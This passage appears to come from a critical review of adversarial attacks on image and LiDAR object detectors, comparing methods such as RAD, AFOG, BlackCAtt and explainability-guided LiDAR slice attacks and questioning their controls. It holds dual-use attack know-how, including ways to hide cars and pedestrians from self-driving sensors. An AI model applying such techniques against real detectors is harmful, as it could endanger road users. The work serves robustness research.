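Chen and colleagues perturbed all 5,000 images in the COCO validation set and tested them on eight other detectors. As a control, they resized the images in the same way and added random noise with a standard deviation of 9 levels. The table gives mAP for two of the detectors and averages over all eight, which were calculated from the paper's results. DAG is an earlier attack that targets the class probabilities of thousands of candidate boxes, here the 3,000 most confident. Dfool lowers the confidence of the boxes that the detector found in the clean image. The cross-domain attack uses a network trained on paintings to generate perturbations that fool a classifier.

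| Images | Faster R-CNN | EfficientDet | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40.7 | 53.9 | 42.4 |
| Resized, with random noise | 31.6 | 48.6 | 35.2 |
| Dfool | 29.8 | 47.5 | 33.8 |
| DAG | 23.4 | 40.6 | 27.5 |
| Cross-domain attack | 22.8 | 42.3 | 26.5 |
| RAD without dimmed copies | 20.5 | 39.9 | 25.0 |
| RAD | 17.0 | 35.0 | 21.1 |

RAD did the most damage to every unseen detector. On YOLOv3 itself, RAD and DAG were about equally destructive, reducing mAP to 0.7 and 0.6, so RAD's advantage is in transfer. RAD more than halved mAP on six of the eight detectors, but cut it by just under half on Hybrid Task Cascade, a two-stage detector, and by about a third on EfficientDet. The paper's abstract slightly overstates this result by saying that mAP more than halved on all eight.

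Faster R-CNN lost 23.7 points under RAD and 9.1 points from resizing and noise alone. This control is probably too harsh, since its noise was stronger than RAD's typical change of about 6.5 levels. Even so, comparing attacked images with clean, full-resolution ones clearly exaggerates the attack's effect.

The detectors made several kinds of error. When Chen and colleagues compared only the class labels, Faster R-CNN was right 58.0% of the time under RAD and 63.3% under DAG. Average overlap with the true boxes and the share of objects found were also about six points lower under RAD than under DAG. In one example, five unseen detectors all missed a laptop, a keyboard and a mouse, and four reported a bed that wasn't there.

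The perturbations also harmed instance segmentation, the task of outlining each object's pixels. Mask R-CNN does both detection and segmentation. Its segmentation mAP fell from 38.0 to 17.9 on images built on YOLOv3 and to 11.6 on images built on RetinaNet, compared with 31.0 for resizing and noise. The RetinaNet result is hard to reconcile with the paper's detection results, where Mask R-CNN scored 29.3 mAP on images built on RetinaNet and 20.4 on images built on YOLOv3. Its detection and segmentation scores are close on clean images, so the two experiments may have used different settings.

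RAD's large perturbation budget also makes the attack more effective. Chen and colleagues found that mAP fell especially steeply as they raised the limit from 8 to 12 levels, so RAD would look weaker at the common limit of 8. Nguyen and colleagues, who did not rerun RAD, criticise the large budget and argue that the attacker has to know the detector's architecture. Their argument about architecture doesn't fit the main experiment, where a single set of images generated using YOLOv3 harmed all eight target detectors.

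### How much does the map contribute?

RAD beats DAG by 6.4 points on average, but 3.9 of those points appear only when the attacker adds the dimmed copies. Without the copies, RAD is barely better than DAG on EfficientDet. Chen and colleagues didn't report DAG with dimmed copies, so the 6.4-point gap is between RAD with a transfer technique and DAG without one.

The dimmed copies may not help DAG as much as they helped RAD. Chen and colleagues tried three add-ons for RAD, and only the dimmed copies helped much. Smoothing the gradient, which imitates averaging over shifted copies, weakened the attack slightly, raising average mAP from 25.0 to 25.7. Randomly resizing the image lowered the mAP of Hybrid Task Cascade by just 0.3 points. When the team attacked a classifier with PGD and tested the images on detectors, dimmed copies weakened the attack. Faster R-CNN's mAP was 37.1 with the copies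 and 35.4 without them. This is weak evidence about DAG, though, because both versions did less damage than random noise.

In this comparison, the relevance loss can account for at most the remaining 2.5 points. Chen and colleagues made the comparison fairer by giving DAG the same update rule as RAD, but DAG attacks 3,000 boxes and RAD attacks 20. The number of outputs attacked matters little for RAD, which left Faster R-CNN between 20.5 and 20.7 mAP with 10, 20 or 30 selected. It may matter more for losses on the predictions themselves. Dfool, which also targets a limited number of confident boxes, left Faster R-CNN at 29.8 mAP, about nine points higher than RAD without copies. The relevance loss therefore contributes a lot if Dfool is the right comparison, but only a little if DAG is. Lowering the confidence of the same 20 outputs, with the same updates and the same dimmed copies, would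 show how much the relevance loss adds, but the paper doesn't include this test.

The choice of output to explain had a larger effect. The attacker can compute a relevance map for a box's position or size as well as for its class. Without dimmed copies, suppressing the map for box size left Faster R-CNN at 32.5 mAP, slightly higher than resizing and random noise did, while suppressing the map for class left it at 20.5. SSD512, which starts at 29.3, fell to 26.0 for size, 22.8 for position and 18.1 for class. Suppressing a relevance map is therefore not enough by itself to make an attack transfer. The size attack was also weak on the surrogate, YOLOv3, which it left at 14.7 mAP compared with 1.2 for the class attack, so poor optimisation may explain part of the failure.

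### Do detectors share relevance maps?

Chen and colleagues attribute the transfer to similarities between different detectors' relevance maps. They show, for example, that three detectors have similar maps for a picture of a stop sign, and argue that relevance depends on the data and not on the model. They reason that if the maps are the same, disrupting the surrogate's map also disrupts the others.

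The pictures make the first half of this argument plausible, but the second half doesn't follow. As with classifiers, two detectors can both rely on the stop sign while using different features of it. The argument also needs relevance maps to be similar across detectors, but a map that didn't depend on the model at all would fail the sanity checks of Adebayo and colleagues and be a poor guide to how any particular detector could fail. Chen and colleagues show the unseen detectors' predictions on perturbed images but not their relevance maps. A direct test would measure how much each target's map changes and whether the images with the largest changes are the ones where detection fails.

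Even a strong correlation would not show that distorted maps cause detectors to fail, because the distortion may be a result of the failure. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, ran PGD and other standard attacks on DETR and examined its attention maps, which show how strongly each location in the image draws on the others. The highlighted regions shrank, although none of the attacks targeted attention.

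A rival explanation is that detectors share feature extractors. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*, Ding and colleagues point out that the later parts of detectors vary a great deal, while the backbone, the network that extracts features from the image, is often similar or even identical. Chen and colleagues give a similar reason for why the class map works best, which is that detectors usually contain a pre-trained classifier. In their experiment, none of the targets had YOLOv3's backbone, so an identical backbone can't be the cause. But four of the eight targets shared the ResNeXt-101 backbone, so the eight results are less independent than they look.

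Ding and colleagues tested their idea with an attack that uses no relevance map. The attacker pushes the backbone's features away from an amplified copy of the clean features, which suppresses the strong responses on an object and strengthens the weaker ones around it. With YOLOv3 as the surrogate, and with the same two transfer techniques added to every attack, the average mAP of seven unseen detectors on 2,000 images fell from about 64 to the following levels:

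| Attack | What the attacker disrupts | mAP on unseen detectors |
|---|---|---|
| TOG | the detector's output | 37.3 |
| NAA | features weighted by attribution | 31.6 |
| RPA | features weighted by attribution | 29.4 |
| NRDM | features, unweighted | 27.2 |
| Ding and colleagues' attack | features, with the amplified copy | 15.0 |

Disrupting features clearly transferred better than attacking the output. Weighting the features by attribution didn't help with this surrogate, but RPA did better than NRDM with each of the other three. The comparison didn't include RAD, but it tested attacks on equal terms, unlike RAD's own comparison with DAG. It also shows that an attack can transfer well between detectors without using an explanation.

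### Transformer detectors

RAD's original targets all date from 2020 or earlier and use convolutional backbones. *Gradient-guided hierarchical feature attack for object detector* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) later reported results for transformer-based detectors, and *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) reprints them. RAD left DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone at 27.2 mAP and a detector with a Swin transformer backbone at 47.2, while DAG left them at 28.6 and 50.7. Yahn and colleagues measured 42.1 and 56.8 on clean images for detectors of these types. If Wang and colleagues' detectors started at similar levels, RAD reduced mAP by about 35% for DETR and 17% for the Swin detector, compared with 58% for Faster R-CNN in 2020.

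RAD's lead over DAG also shrank, to 1.4 points on DETR and 3.5 on Swin, although DAG ran for 50 iterations and RAD for only 10. Wang and colleagues' own attack, which disrupts internal features, brought DETR down to 12.7 with 50 iterations. Perturbations can transfer from convolutional networks to transformers, so an inability to transfer doesn't explain RAD's weak result. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, the full version of their attack, built on YOLOv3, cut DETR from 62.3 to 11.1 mAP.

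I found no tests of RAD on detectors from 2025 or 2026, and the recent papers repeat Wang and colleagues' figures. RAD would probably be less effective against current detectors. Nguyen and colleagues found that another transfer attack, EBAD, was less effective against newer detectors, reducing mAP by less than 10% on three of them.

The closest successor to RAD is a white-box attack on attention. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) runs the detector on the clean image, finds the locations inside the detected boxes and records how strongly each attends to every other location. It then chooses a corrupted pattern, such as equal attention everywhere, and uses PGD to push the real pattern towards it. The loss does not use the detector's predictions. The attention pattern is not strictly an attribution map, because attention weights show where the network gathers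 information rather than what contributes to an output.

With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and ten steps, the attack reduced DETR from 42.1 to 0.97 mAP. Random noise of the same size left it at 39.9, and AFOG, an attack on the detector's predictions, left it at 4.1. Reversing the order of the attention weights, shuffling them or moving their peak to the least relevant location also reduced DETR to below 3 mAP. Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that attention itself is the weakness.

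Other results in the paper make that less certain. AFOG targets the scores that the network turns into attention weights. When Jayasundara and colleagues targeted the weights themselves, DETR kept 7.96 mAP, more than under AFOG. The form of the loss therefore mattered more than attacking attention, much as the log ratio did for AoA. Attacking only the first attention layer, which reads directly from the convolutional backbone, still left just 3.60 mAP. The perturbation may be working by corrupting the backbone's features, which it can reach through the attention scores. Pushing the same layer's features away from their clean values, without using attention, would help test this explanation.

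The attack transfers somewhat better than AFOG. Perturbations built on DETR reduced DINO, a later detector in the same family, from 49.2 to 12.19 mAP, compared with 17.81 for AFOG. Perturbations built on DINO reduced DETR to 12.35, compared with 13.20 for AFOG. This is better evidence for targeting internal maps than RAD's comparison with DAG, because both attacks had the same budget and number of steps. But both detectors had ResNet-50 backbones, and Jayasundara and colleagues didn't test transfer to a convolutional detector, which could be much harder. When Nazeri and colleagues built PGD perturbations on DETR, other versions of DETR lost slightly more accuracy than the surrogate did, while Faster R-CNN lost only about 55% as much.

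### The AOCO dataset

Chen and colleagues used RAD to make a public test set, Adversarial Objects in Context (AOCO), from the 5,000 images of the COCO validation set. It contains 5,000 images perturbed by attacking YOLOv3, for testing detection, and 5,000 perturbed by attacking Mask R-CNN, for testing segmentation. Anyone can test a detector without implementing an attack by comparing its mAP on AOCO with its mAP on the original COCO images.

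A fixed set of images can't measure robust accuracy, because the perturbations don't adapt to the detector under test. A new detector may score well because it differs from YOLOv3, and still fail against an attack that uses its own gradients. Part of any drop from COCO to AOCO comes from the smaller images, whose longer side is 416 pixels in the detection set and 448 in the segmentation set. Resized clean images would be a fairer baseline. Chen and colleagues also suggest using AOCO for adversarial training, but it contains perturbed copies of the COCO validation images, so a detector trained on it could no longer be fairly evaluated on that validation set.

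## Which pixels or laser points should be changed to make a detector fail?

RAD changes every pixel and uses its relevance map only in the loss. Other attacks use such a map of the detector to determine where to make changes. These changes include patches, perturbations spread over the whole image, and changes to small sets of pixels or to laser scanner points.

### Placing patches with Grad-CAM

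*Object Hider* (Zhao, Yan and Wei, 2020) describes the team's entry in an Alibaba competition to hide objects from four detectors by covering parts of each picture with patches. Contestants had access to two of the detectors, YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN, while the other two were hidden. Entries scored higher for removing more detection boxes and changing fewer pixels, so it mattered where the patches were placed.

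Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map, which loses information about location, and it explains only one score. Zhao and colleagues instead multiply the gradient and the activation at each location. They compute such a map $h^b$ for every box b and add the maps up:

$$H = \sum_{b} \frac{h^b - \mathrm{mean}(h^b)}{\mathrm{sd}(h^b)}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Area}_b}$$

The standard deviation (sd) puts all boxes on the same scale, and the area term stops small boxes from dominating. Zhao and colleagues repeat this for several layers, place patches on the regions with the highest heatmap values, and fill the patches using the fast gradient sign method.

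Zhao and colleagues also tried a placement method that uses no explanation. They ran an ordinary attack on the whole picture for each of several detectors, recorded where the perturbation was largest, and chose locations by a vote across the detectors. In its basic form, this method scored 1,507, against 1,390 for the heat map. With thinner, grid-like patches of several sizes, voting scored 3,071 and the heat map 2,713. They point out that the sensitive locations can move during an attack, and a heat map of the clean picture can't reflect those changes. They didn't test random placement, so we can't tell from these scores whether the heat map was better than chance.

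### A map learned during the attack

AFOG, the white-box attack by Yahn and colleagues, updates its map at every step. It multiplies an ordinary perturbation P by a map A that has one weight per pixel value:

$$x_k = \Pi\left(x + A_k \odot P_k\right)$$

$$A_{k+1} = A_k + \alpha_A\,\mathrm{norm}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_k}\right), \qquad P_{k+1} = P_k + \alpha_P\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial P_k}\right)$$

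The loss L grows as the detector's boxes and labels move away from its predictions on the clean picture. The map A starts at 1 everywhere, the perturbation starts as random noise, and Π clips the result to the budget. The attacker runs ten steps. Yahn and colleagues call A an attention map, but it is part of the attack and separate from the attention inside a transformer.

AFOG's map weights depend on the perturbation P as well as on the detector's sensitivity to each pixel. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a pixel of the attacked image, then by the chain rule the gradient for that pixel's map weight, before clipping, is g × P. Suppose two pixels both have a gradient of 2, and the random start has raised the first by 3 levels and lowered the second by 3. A gradient map would score them the same because the detector is equally sensitive to both. In AFOG, the products are 6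 and −6, so the first pixel's weight rises and the second's falls. The second weight starts to recover only after the updates to P have made that pixel's change positive.

The learned map therefore shows how much the current perturbation is helping at each pixel. An attribution map, by contrast, explains an output for a given picture, and the attacker can compute it without running an attack. AFOG's map is meaningful only with the perturbation it multiplies, and two random starts could give different maps for the same picture and detector. In the examples Yahn and colleagues show, the weights first concentrate on the main objects and later spread to the surroundings, including the sky above a boat.

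AFOG changes about 97% of the pixels, within an L∞ budget of 8/255. Because it clips the perturbation to this budget, a map weight above 1 has no effect on a pixel already at the limit, while a weight below 1 can leave part of the budget unused. The map can still help by changing the path the attack takes over its ten steps.

Yahn and colleagues tested AFOG on twelve detectors with 40 million to about a billion parameters, most of them transformers from the DETR family. They also tried two variants with different losses. AFOG-V pushes the detector towards reporting nothing, and AFOG-F pushes it towards reporting its many low-confidence candidates as real objects. The table shows mAP for six of the detectors.

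| Detector | Clean | AFOG | AFOG-V | AFOG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| ViTDet | 54.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

Yahn and colleagues ran the attack with and without the map to measure the map's effect. The map improved the attack by 15.1% on average, measured as the relative difference in mAP under attack. The largest improvement was 30.6%, on InternImage, where AFOG cut mAP from 56.9 to 7.3. At that level, a 30.6% difference is only two or three points, so the attack without the map must already have cut mAP to about 10. Changing the loss made a much larger difference on some detectors. On DETA, switching from AFOG to AFOG-V lowered mAP by a further 22 points.

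This modest gain may come from a change in the effective step size rather than from choosing good locations, because a weight above 1 enlarges the perturbation at that pixel. Yahn and colleagues tuned the map's learning rate and found that 0.1 worked best on three detectors, but they don't report results without the map and with a retuned step size. Shuffling the map's weights across pixels would be another useful control.

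Comparisons with other attacks also leave it unclear whether the map helps. The paper reports an 82.7% improvement over the next strongest attack on Swin, but that attack computed its perturbations on a surrogate model, whereas AFOG uses the target's own gradients. The fairer comparison is with TOG, a white-box attack that uses no map, on three convolutional detectors with the same L∞ budget. AFOG lowered mAP slightly further than TOG on Faster R-CNN (to 2.4, against 2.6) and SSD (0.5 against 0.9), but less on YOLOv3 (2.3 against 0.6).

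The learned map can also emphasize the wrong part of a picture. AFOG most often failed by leaving the main subject intact. In one example, the map gave a lot of weight to a distant person, and the attack made the detector report several nonexistent objects there. In another, AFOG missed a fire hydrant entirely.

### Finding the pixels that are enough for a detection

An attacker who can't read gradients can look for important pixels by covering parts of the picture and checking the output. Navaratnarajah and colleagues do this in BlackCAtt, a black-box attack on detectors that changes only pixels in a minimal sufficient pixel set. Such a set still produces the detection when a fixed value masks every other pixel, and no smaller part of it would do so.

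They find these sets with a tool called ReX. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) defines a pixel's responsibility as 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains it, or zero if no such set exists. Computing this exactly for every pixel is intractable, so ReX starts by splitting the picture into four random rectangles and testing every combination of them. Suppose rectangles 1 and 2 together are enough for the label "bus", rectangles 1, 3 and 4 together are also enough, and no smaller combination is. Rectangles 1 and 2 then have a responsibility of 1/2, and rectangles 3 and 4 have 1/3.

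ReX then splits the responsible rectangles further, keeping the others in the combination visible, until a rectangle contains fewer than ten pixels. It repeats the process from other random splits and averages the results into a map. Finally, it reveals pixels in order of responsibility until the model gives the original label again. These pixels are sufficient to produce the label, but some may be unnecessary. In Chockler and colleagues' tests on classifiers, the sets covered 3% to 5% of the picture on average.

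Navaratnarajah and colleagues also try maps from D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors that Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, introduced. D-RISE darkens random areas of the picture and, for each mask, looks for the candidate prediction most similar to the detection it is explaining. The similarity is a product of three numbers:

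$$s = \mathrm{IoU} \times \cos(\text{class probabilities}) \times \text{objectness}$$

D-RISE weights each mask by the product of three numbers. If the best candidate under a mask has an IoU of 0.8 with the original box, a cosine similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.5, the mask gets a weight of 0.36. The weight is low if any of the three numbers is low, so a pixel can matter for a box's position as well as for its label. The map is the weighted sum of all the masks, usually 5,000 of them. Computing it took about 70 seconds per picture for YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN. D-RISE needs class probabilities, and objectness where the detector provides it, while ReX can work with only labels and boxes.

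### Evidence outside the box

For YOLO, 62.45% of the sufficient sets were not fully inside the detected box, compared with 63% for RT-DETR. Navaratnarajah and colleagues report about 75% for Faster R-CNN, but their breakdown for that detector adds up to more than 100%.

The 62.45% includes sets with only a single pixel outside the box, so the finding is less dramatic than it sounds. The paper's figures for different confidence levels imply that, on YOLO, an average of about 86% of a set lay inside the box. The share was 94% for the most confident detections and 53% for the least confident. Fewer than 1% of YOLO's sets lay entirely outside. Some of the pixels outside the box may be ones the detector doesn't need, left over from ReX's blocks.

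Detectors do use some context, though. Petsiuk and colleagues found that ski poles helped a detector find skis and that a tap helped it locate a sink. *You Only Explain Once* (Kelly, Chockler and colleagues, 2023), an earlier adaptation of ReX to detectors, excluded such evidence by confining each explanation to its box, on the grounds that the box already contains everything needed for the label. Petsiuk's findings are compatible with that claim, because a picture can have several sets of pixels that are each sufficient for a detection. The pixels inside the box may be enough even if ReX finds another set that extends beyond it, so finding such a set shows that the detector can use the context, but not that it has to.

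This distinction matters to an attacker who wants to leave the object untouched. Navaratnarajah and colleagues tested it by applying simple one-step changes, such as blur or noise, to either part of the set. On YOLO, changing the part inside the box removed the detection 7.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the part outside. Successful changes covered about 950 pixels on average outside the box and 3,000 inside. On RT-DETR, both rates were 0.1% or less. In the paper's most striking example, a slight blur outside a cake's box makes the detection disappear, but YOLO was only 27% confident in the cake to begin with.

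### How BlackCAtt perturbs the set

BlackCAtt has two basic versions. Both add noise and need only labels and box positions. In the blended version, the attacker adds the ReX map for the detection to one for "no detection". They then try adding noise separately to the pixels in the set that lie outside the box, those inside it, and the whole set, using several noise strengths. If an attempt succeeds, they look for a weaker or smaller change that still works, keeping the pixels with the highest combined scores.

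The Gaussian version makes smoother changes. The attacker picks between 3 and 15 peaks of a single map within the set and centres a bell-shaped bump on each. The strength of the noise at position u is

$$P(u) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert u - p_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the position of a peak, $\alpha_i$ its height on the map and $\sigma_i$ the width of the bump. The noise is strongest at the peaks and fades with distance. The attacker tries several numbers of peaks and widths and keeps the best result.

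The main tests used COCO pictures with exactly one detection. The table gives success rates on the smallest version of YOLOv11 when the change had to stay below 0.05 on LPIPS. LPIPS measures the visible difference between two pictures by comparing their features in a separate network.

| Where the noise goes | Remove the object | Change its label | Add a false object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
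| Band around the edge of the box | 10.0% | 4.4% | 23.1% |
| Blended version, ReX maps | 28.4% | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Gaussian version, D-RISE map | 32.7% | 21.8% | 53.3% |

Guided noise clearly does better than noise over the whole picture or around the box, but this comparison doesn't show how much the map itself helps. The paper includes no test with the same bumps at random positions inside the box, where changes are more effective anyway. BlackCAtt also tries many combinations of region, width and strength for each picture, so part of its advantage may come from having more attempts. The causal definition doesn't seem essential, because the D-RISE map worked about as well as ReX's once Navaratnarajah and colleagues had extracted a sufficient set from it.

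### Adding the map to stronger attacks

A more informative experiment took three existing black-box attacks that use the detector's confidence scores and confined each to the sufficient set. Square Attack and the Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack (PRFA) normally change nearly the whole picture, and had an L2 budget of 4/255, scaled for picture size. Sparse-RS looks for a small number of pixels to change, and was allowed 0.5% of the picture. Each attack could run for up to 3,500 iterations. The table shows success rates on YOLO with and without the restriction.

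| Attack | Remove the object | Change its label | Add a false object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 27.7% → 24.0% | 5.4% → 1.3% | 79.2% → 70.4% |
| PRFA | 17.7% → 11.2% | 0.2% → 0.3% | 55.6% → 56.4% |
| Sparse-RS | 76.9% → 64.1% | 5.6% → 3.2% | 88.2% → 73.7% |

Guidance lowered the success rate in seven of the nine comparisons and raised it by less than one percentage point in the other two, but it made the changes much harder to see. With guidance, Square Attack changed 7.2% of the picture when removing objects, compared with 98.7% without it. The paper says that the success rate stayed similar, which is reasonable for removing objects but not for changing labels, where successes fell by three-quarters.

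A dense attack such as Square Attack or PRFA normally loses some strength when a mask restricts it. The loss is more surprising for Sparse-RS, because choosing the right pixels should matter most under its L0 budget, and both versions changed the same number of pixels. However, Sparse-RS already uses the detector's scores to search for good pixels, so the mask only ruled out pixels it might otherwise have chosen, some of which were evidently better. The mask did make the successful removals less visible, with their average LPIPS falling from 0.241 to 0.065.

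Some of the attacks probably fail because a picture can contain more than one sufficient set. BlackCAtt attacks only one, so another may remain, as in the four-pixel cat example. Chockler and colleagues show a classifier's responsibility map for a bus, with separate peaks on either side of a person blocking the view. The rear tyre alone was enough for the label, but the picture also contained a second sufficient set that shared no pixels with the first. Navaratnarajah and colleagues know of no tool that finds several sufficient sets for a detector, so they couldn't test whether attacking all of them would work better.

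Making the map also takes many queries. Finding a sufficient set adds about 2,125 per picture, which the paper's query counts leave out. To remove an object, Sparse-RS needed 432 queries on average without the map and 268 with it, or nearly 2,400 when the queries for making the map are included. The attacker can reuse the map for other goals on the same picture, but the averages for all three goals still add up to about 3,200 queries with the map, compared with about 1,470 without it. These averages seem to cover only successful attacks, so they are a rough guide to how many queries an attacker would need.

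The version of ReX by Kelly and colleagues explains all the objects in a picture at once, and needed 271 queries for ten objects on YOLO, compared with 2,071 for the original tool. It saves queries by discarding most combinations early, so its sets may be larger than necessary. The box that the detector returns could also replace the map. Since most of a typical sufficient set lies inside the box, confining Square Attack to it might give much of the same reduction in visible change without extra queries. Navaratnarajah and colleagues didn't include this control.

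Guidance had broadly similar effects on RT-DETR, which was harder to attack. With guidance, the success rate for removing an object fell from 8.1% to 4.7% for Square Attack and from 18.0% to 17.1% for Sparse-RS. Against YOLO on pictures with several objects, guidance barely changed the success of either attack. A score-based form of the Gaussian attack did best on these pictures, removing objects in 16.0% of cases, compared with 13.0% for unguided Sparse-RS. The paper describes this as a small experiment on 200 pictures, so the three-point gap is weak evidence that the Gaussian attack is better.

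### Laser points and angular slices

Many self-driving cars also carry LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a 3D cloud of points. A LiDAR detector draws 3D boxes around the cars and people in the cloud. You, Xu and Demetriou (2026), in *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, tested whether an attribution map can show which points to disturb in order to hide an object. They simulated every perturbation by editing recorded point clouds, so their results don't show that the attack would work on the road.

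Their map is based on Integrated Gradients, with a path that moves points instead of dimming pixels. If b is a chosen base point and p is a point on the car, step N of M places the point at

$$p' = b + \frac{N}{M}(p - b)$$

The car expands from a single spot at b to its full shape over 25 steps. At each step, You and colleagues run the detector and keep only the gradients of the prediction that best overlaps the car. They add these up to get a contribution for each point. They then rotate and scale every car to the same frame, divide the frame into a 64 × 32 grid seen from above, and sum the contributions in each cell over thousands of scenes. This produces one map for the whole class "car", and a second map covers pedestrians.

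To attack a new scene, the attacker divides the region around the target into slices one degree wide, as seen from the sensor. The attacker scores each slice by the map values of its points, then either removes the points in the highest-scoring slices or shifts them along the laser's line of sight. The budget is the number of slices changed, which works much like an L0 budget except that the attacker chooses groups of points instead of single pixels.

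On nuScenes, a large set of driving scenes, a guided attack using 20 slices hid 96.55% of cars between 5 and 8 metres away. Two unguided baselines hid 78.29% by shifting points and 73.47% by removing them. The baseline that shifted points is the better comparison because the guided attack also shifted them. The guided attack hid 18 percentage points more cars than that baseline, slightly less than the "over 20" the paper states. For pedestrians in KITTI, another driving dataset, a guided attack using three slices hid 97.0% and the baselines hid about 74%.

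These baselines disturb the centre of the object, as earlier attacks did. The map for cars is brightest along the edges and corners, where most of the laser points fall, and partly negative in the middle. The baselines may therefore do worse than random selection on cars, so it is important to test random selection too. You et al. did this on KITTI with PointPillars, a common LiDAR detector. Guided selection reduced the detector's recall, the share of cars it found, to zero with 30 slices. Random selection required 50, the entire region around the car.

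Another of their tests allows a comparison between attacks on the same number of slices, although they don't make it. They chose the 30 best slices, then randomly dropped some from the attack. With 10 dropped, the success rate fell from 99.2% to 59.1%. Choosing the 20 best slices from the start gave 87.7% in the same setting. If the dropped slices were left undisturbed, as seems likely, the ranking matters a good deal even among the top 30.

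Both results are good evidence that using the map works better than choosing at random, but simply disturbing the slices with the most points might work equally well. A slice's score depends on all the points inside it, and the map sums contributions over points, so both are biased towards places where LiDAR records many points. You and colleagues also tried choosing slices by their negative contributions, which should mark evidence against a car. This worked less well than using positive contributions but still hid cars, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from disturbing slices with many points, though they didn't test ranking slices by point count.

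The paper concludes that LiDAR detectors concentrate their evidence in a small part of the object. The figures for nearby cars in KITTI only partly support this. Ten guided slices hid 26.5% of the cars and twenty hid 87.7%, so a reliable attack needed about 40% of the region. The conclusion fits distant cars and pedestrians better. Five slices hid 94.5% of cars at around 25 metres, where each car has few points.

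### When another detector's map works better

You et al. also attacked a second detector, SECOND, using maps from different sources. With 30 slices on KITTI, the attack hid 88.12% of cars using SECOND's own map, 94.84% using the map from PointPillars, and 95.29% using the sum of the two. On PointPillars, SECOND's map worked almost as well as PointPillars' own, hiding 97.6% of cars compared with 98.9%.

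This helps an attacker, but it casts doubt on the idea that the map explains the detector under attack. If SECOND's map accurately ranked the places that SECOND relies on most, another detector's map shouldn't beat it. SECOND's gradients may be noisier, which would make its map a poor estimate of its own behaviour. Or the class map may mostly describe where a car's visible surfaces are, which is the same for every detector. The maps also carried over between datasets. On nuScenes, the attack hid 96.6% of cars with a map from KITTI and 96.0% with a map from nuScenes itself. Running the attack with a map from a detector with random weights, similar to Adebayo and colleagues' sanity checks, would help separate the two possibilities.

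The paper claims that the attacker needs only the victim's outputs. But computing the map requires gradients, so the attack is black-box only when the map comes from another model. The experiments with SECOND and PointPillars suggest that a map from one detector can guide an attack on another, at least when the two are trained on similar data.

Attribution maps have also guided attacks on systems that follow one object through a sequence of point clouds. In *Black-box Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attack For 3D Object Tracking*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) rank points by how the tracker's performance varies when it receives only some of them, then concentrate small changes on the most important ones.

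### Why guidance helps some attacks and weakens others

The table compares the three approaches. Their budgets are in different units, so the success rates don't show which attack is strongest.

| Attack | Access | Budget | Control | Effect of the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFOG | weights and gradients | 8/255 per pixel value | same attack, no map | mAP under attack 15.1% lower on average |
| BlackCAtt with Square Attack | boxes, labels and scores | L2 of 4/255 | Square Attack on the whole picture | 24.0% removed instead of 27.7%, with far fewer pixels changed |
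| BlackCAtt with Sparse-RS | boxes, labels and scores | 0.5% of the picture | Sparse-RS on the whole picture | 64.1% removed instead of 76.9%, with less visible changes |
| LiDAR slices | gradients of the target or a surrogate | number of slices | random slices | all cars missed with 30 slices instead of 50 |

How much an attack is allowed to change partly explains whether a map helps. AFOG can change every pixel, so its map adds little, while the LiDAR attacker has to leave most slices alone. But Sparse-RS also has to leave most pixels alone, and the map made it weaker, probably because it gets feedback from the detector's scores and can find good locations without a map. The LiDAR attacker chooses all its slices in advance, and neither it nor the random control gets feedback. A fairer test of the LiDAR map would compare it with a search that picks slices using the detector's confidence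 scores, which You and colleagues' threat model allows.

BlackCAtt confines its search to the sufficient set, so it can't correct any mistake in the set. Quan and colleagues' attack on classifiers avoids this by using the explanation only as a first guess. An attacker could do the same with a sufficient set by starting Sparse-RS inside it and letting the search move outside when progress stalls. That might recover some of the lost success, but it would have to save more than 2,000 queries per picture to offset those needed to compute the explanation map.

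## What does task-specific importance mean in a targeted attack on an object detector?

In a targeted attack on a detector, the attacker picks one object, such as a car, and tries to make the detector report it as something else, such as a bus, without moving its box much. The detector makes many candidate predictions for the car, so the attacker needs more than a map of important pixels. Task-specific importance is a score for deciding which of these predictions to change to "bus" and how strongly to push each one toward that label.

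Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, define success exactly. If the detector finds an object with box b in the clean picture, the attack succeeds when the detector reports some box b′ in the perturbed picture with

$$\mathrm{IoU}(b, b') \ge \tau \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{class}(b') = t$$

where t is the chosen class and τ is the minimum overlap. This definition doesn't require the original label to disappear, so an attack also succeeds if the detector reports the car twice, once as a car and once as a bus.

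### Why changing the final box fails

Suppose two candidates, A and B, cover the same car almost perfectly, and the detector is 90% confident that A is a car and 80% confident that B is. Non-maximum suppression normally keeps A and drops B. If the attacker changes A's label to bus, B becomes the best car candidate. Non-maximum suppression compares only candidates of the same class, so it keeps both, and the detector reports a bus and a car in the same place. Shapira, Bitton and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch*, call this a double detection. The attacker therefore needs to change B as well, just as an attacker trying to hide the car would.

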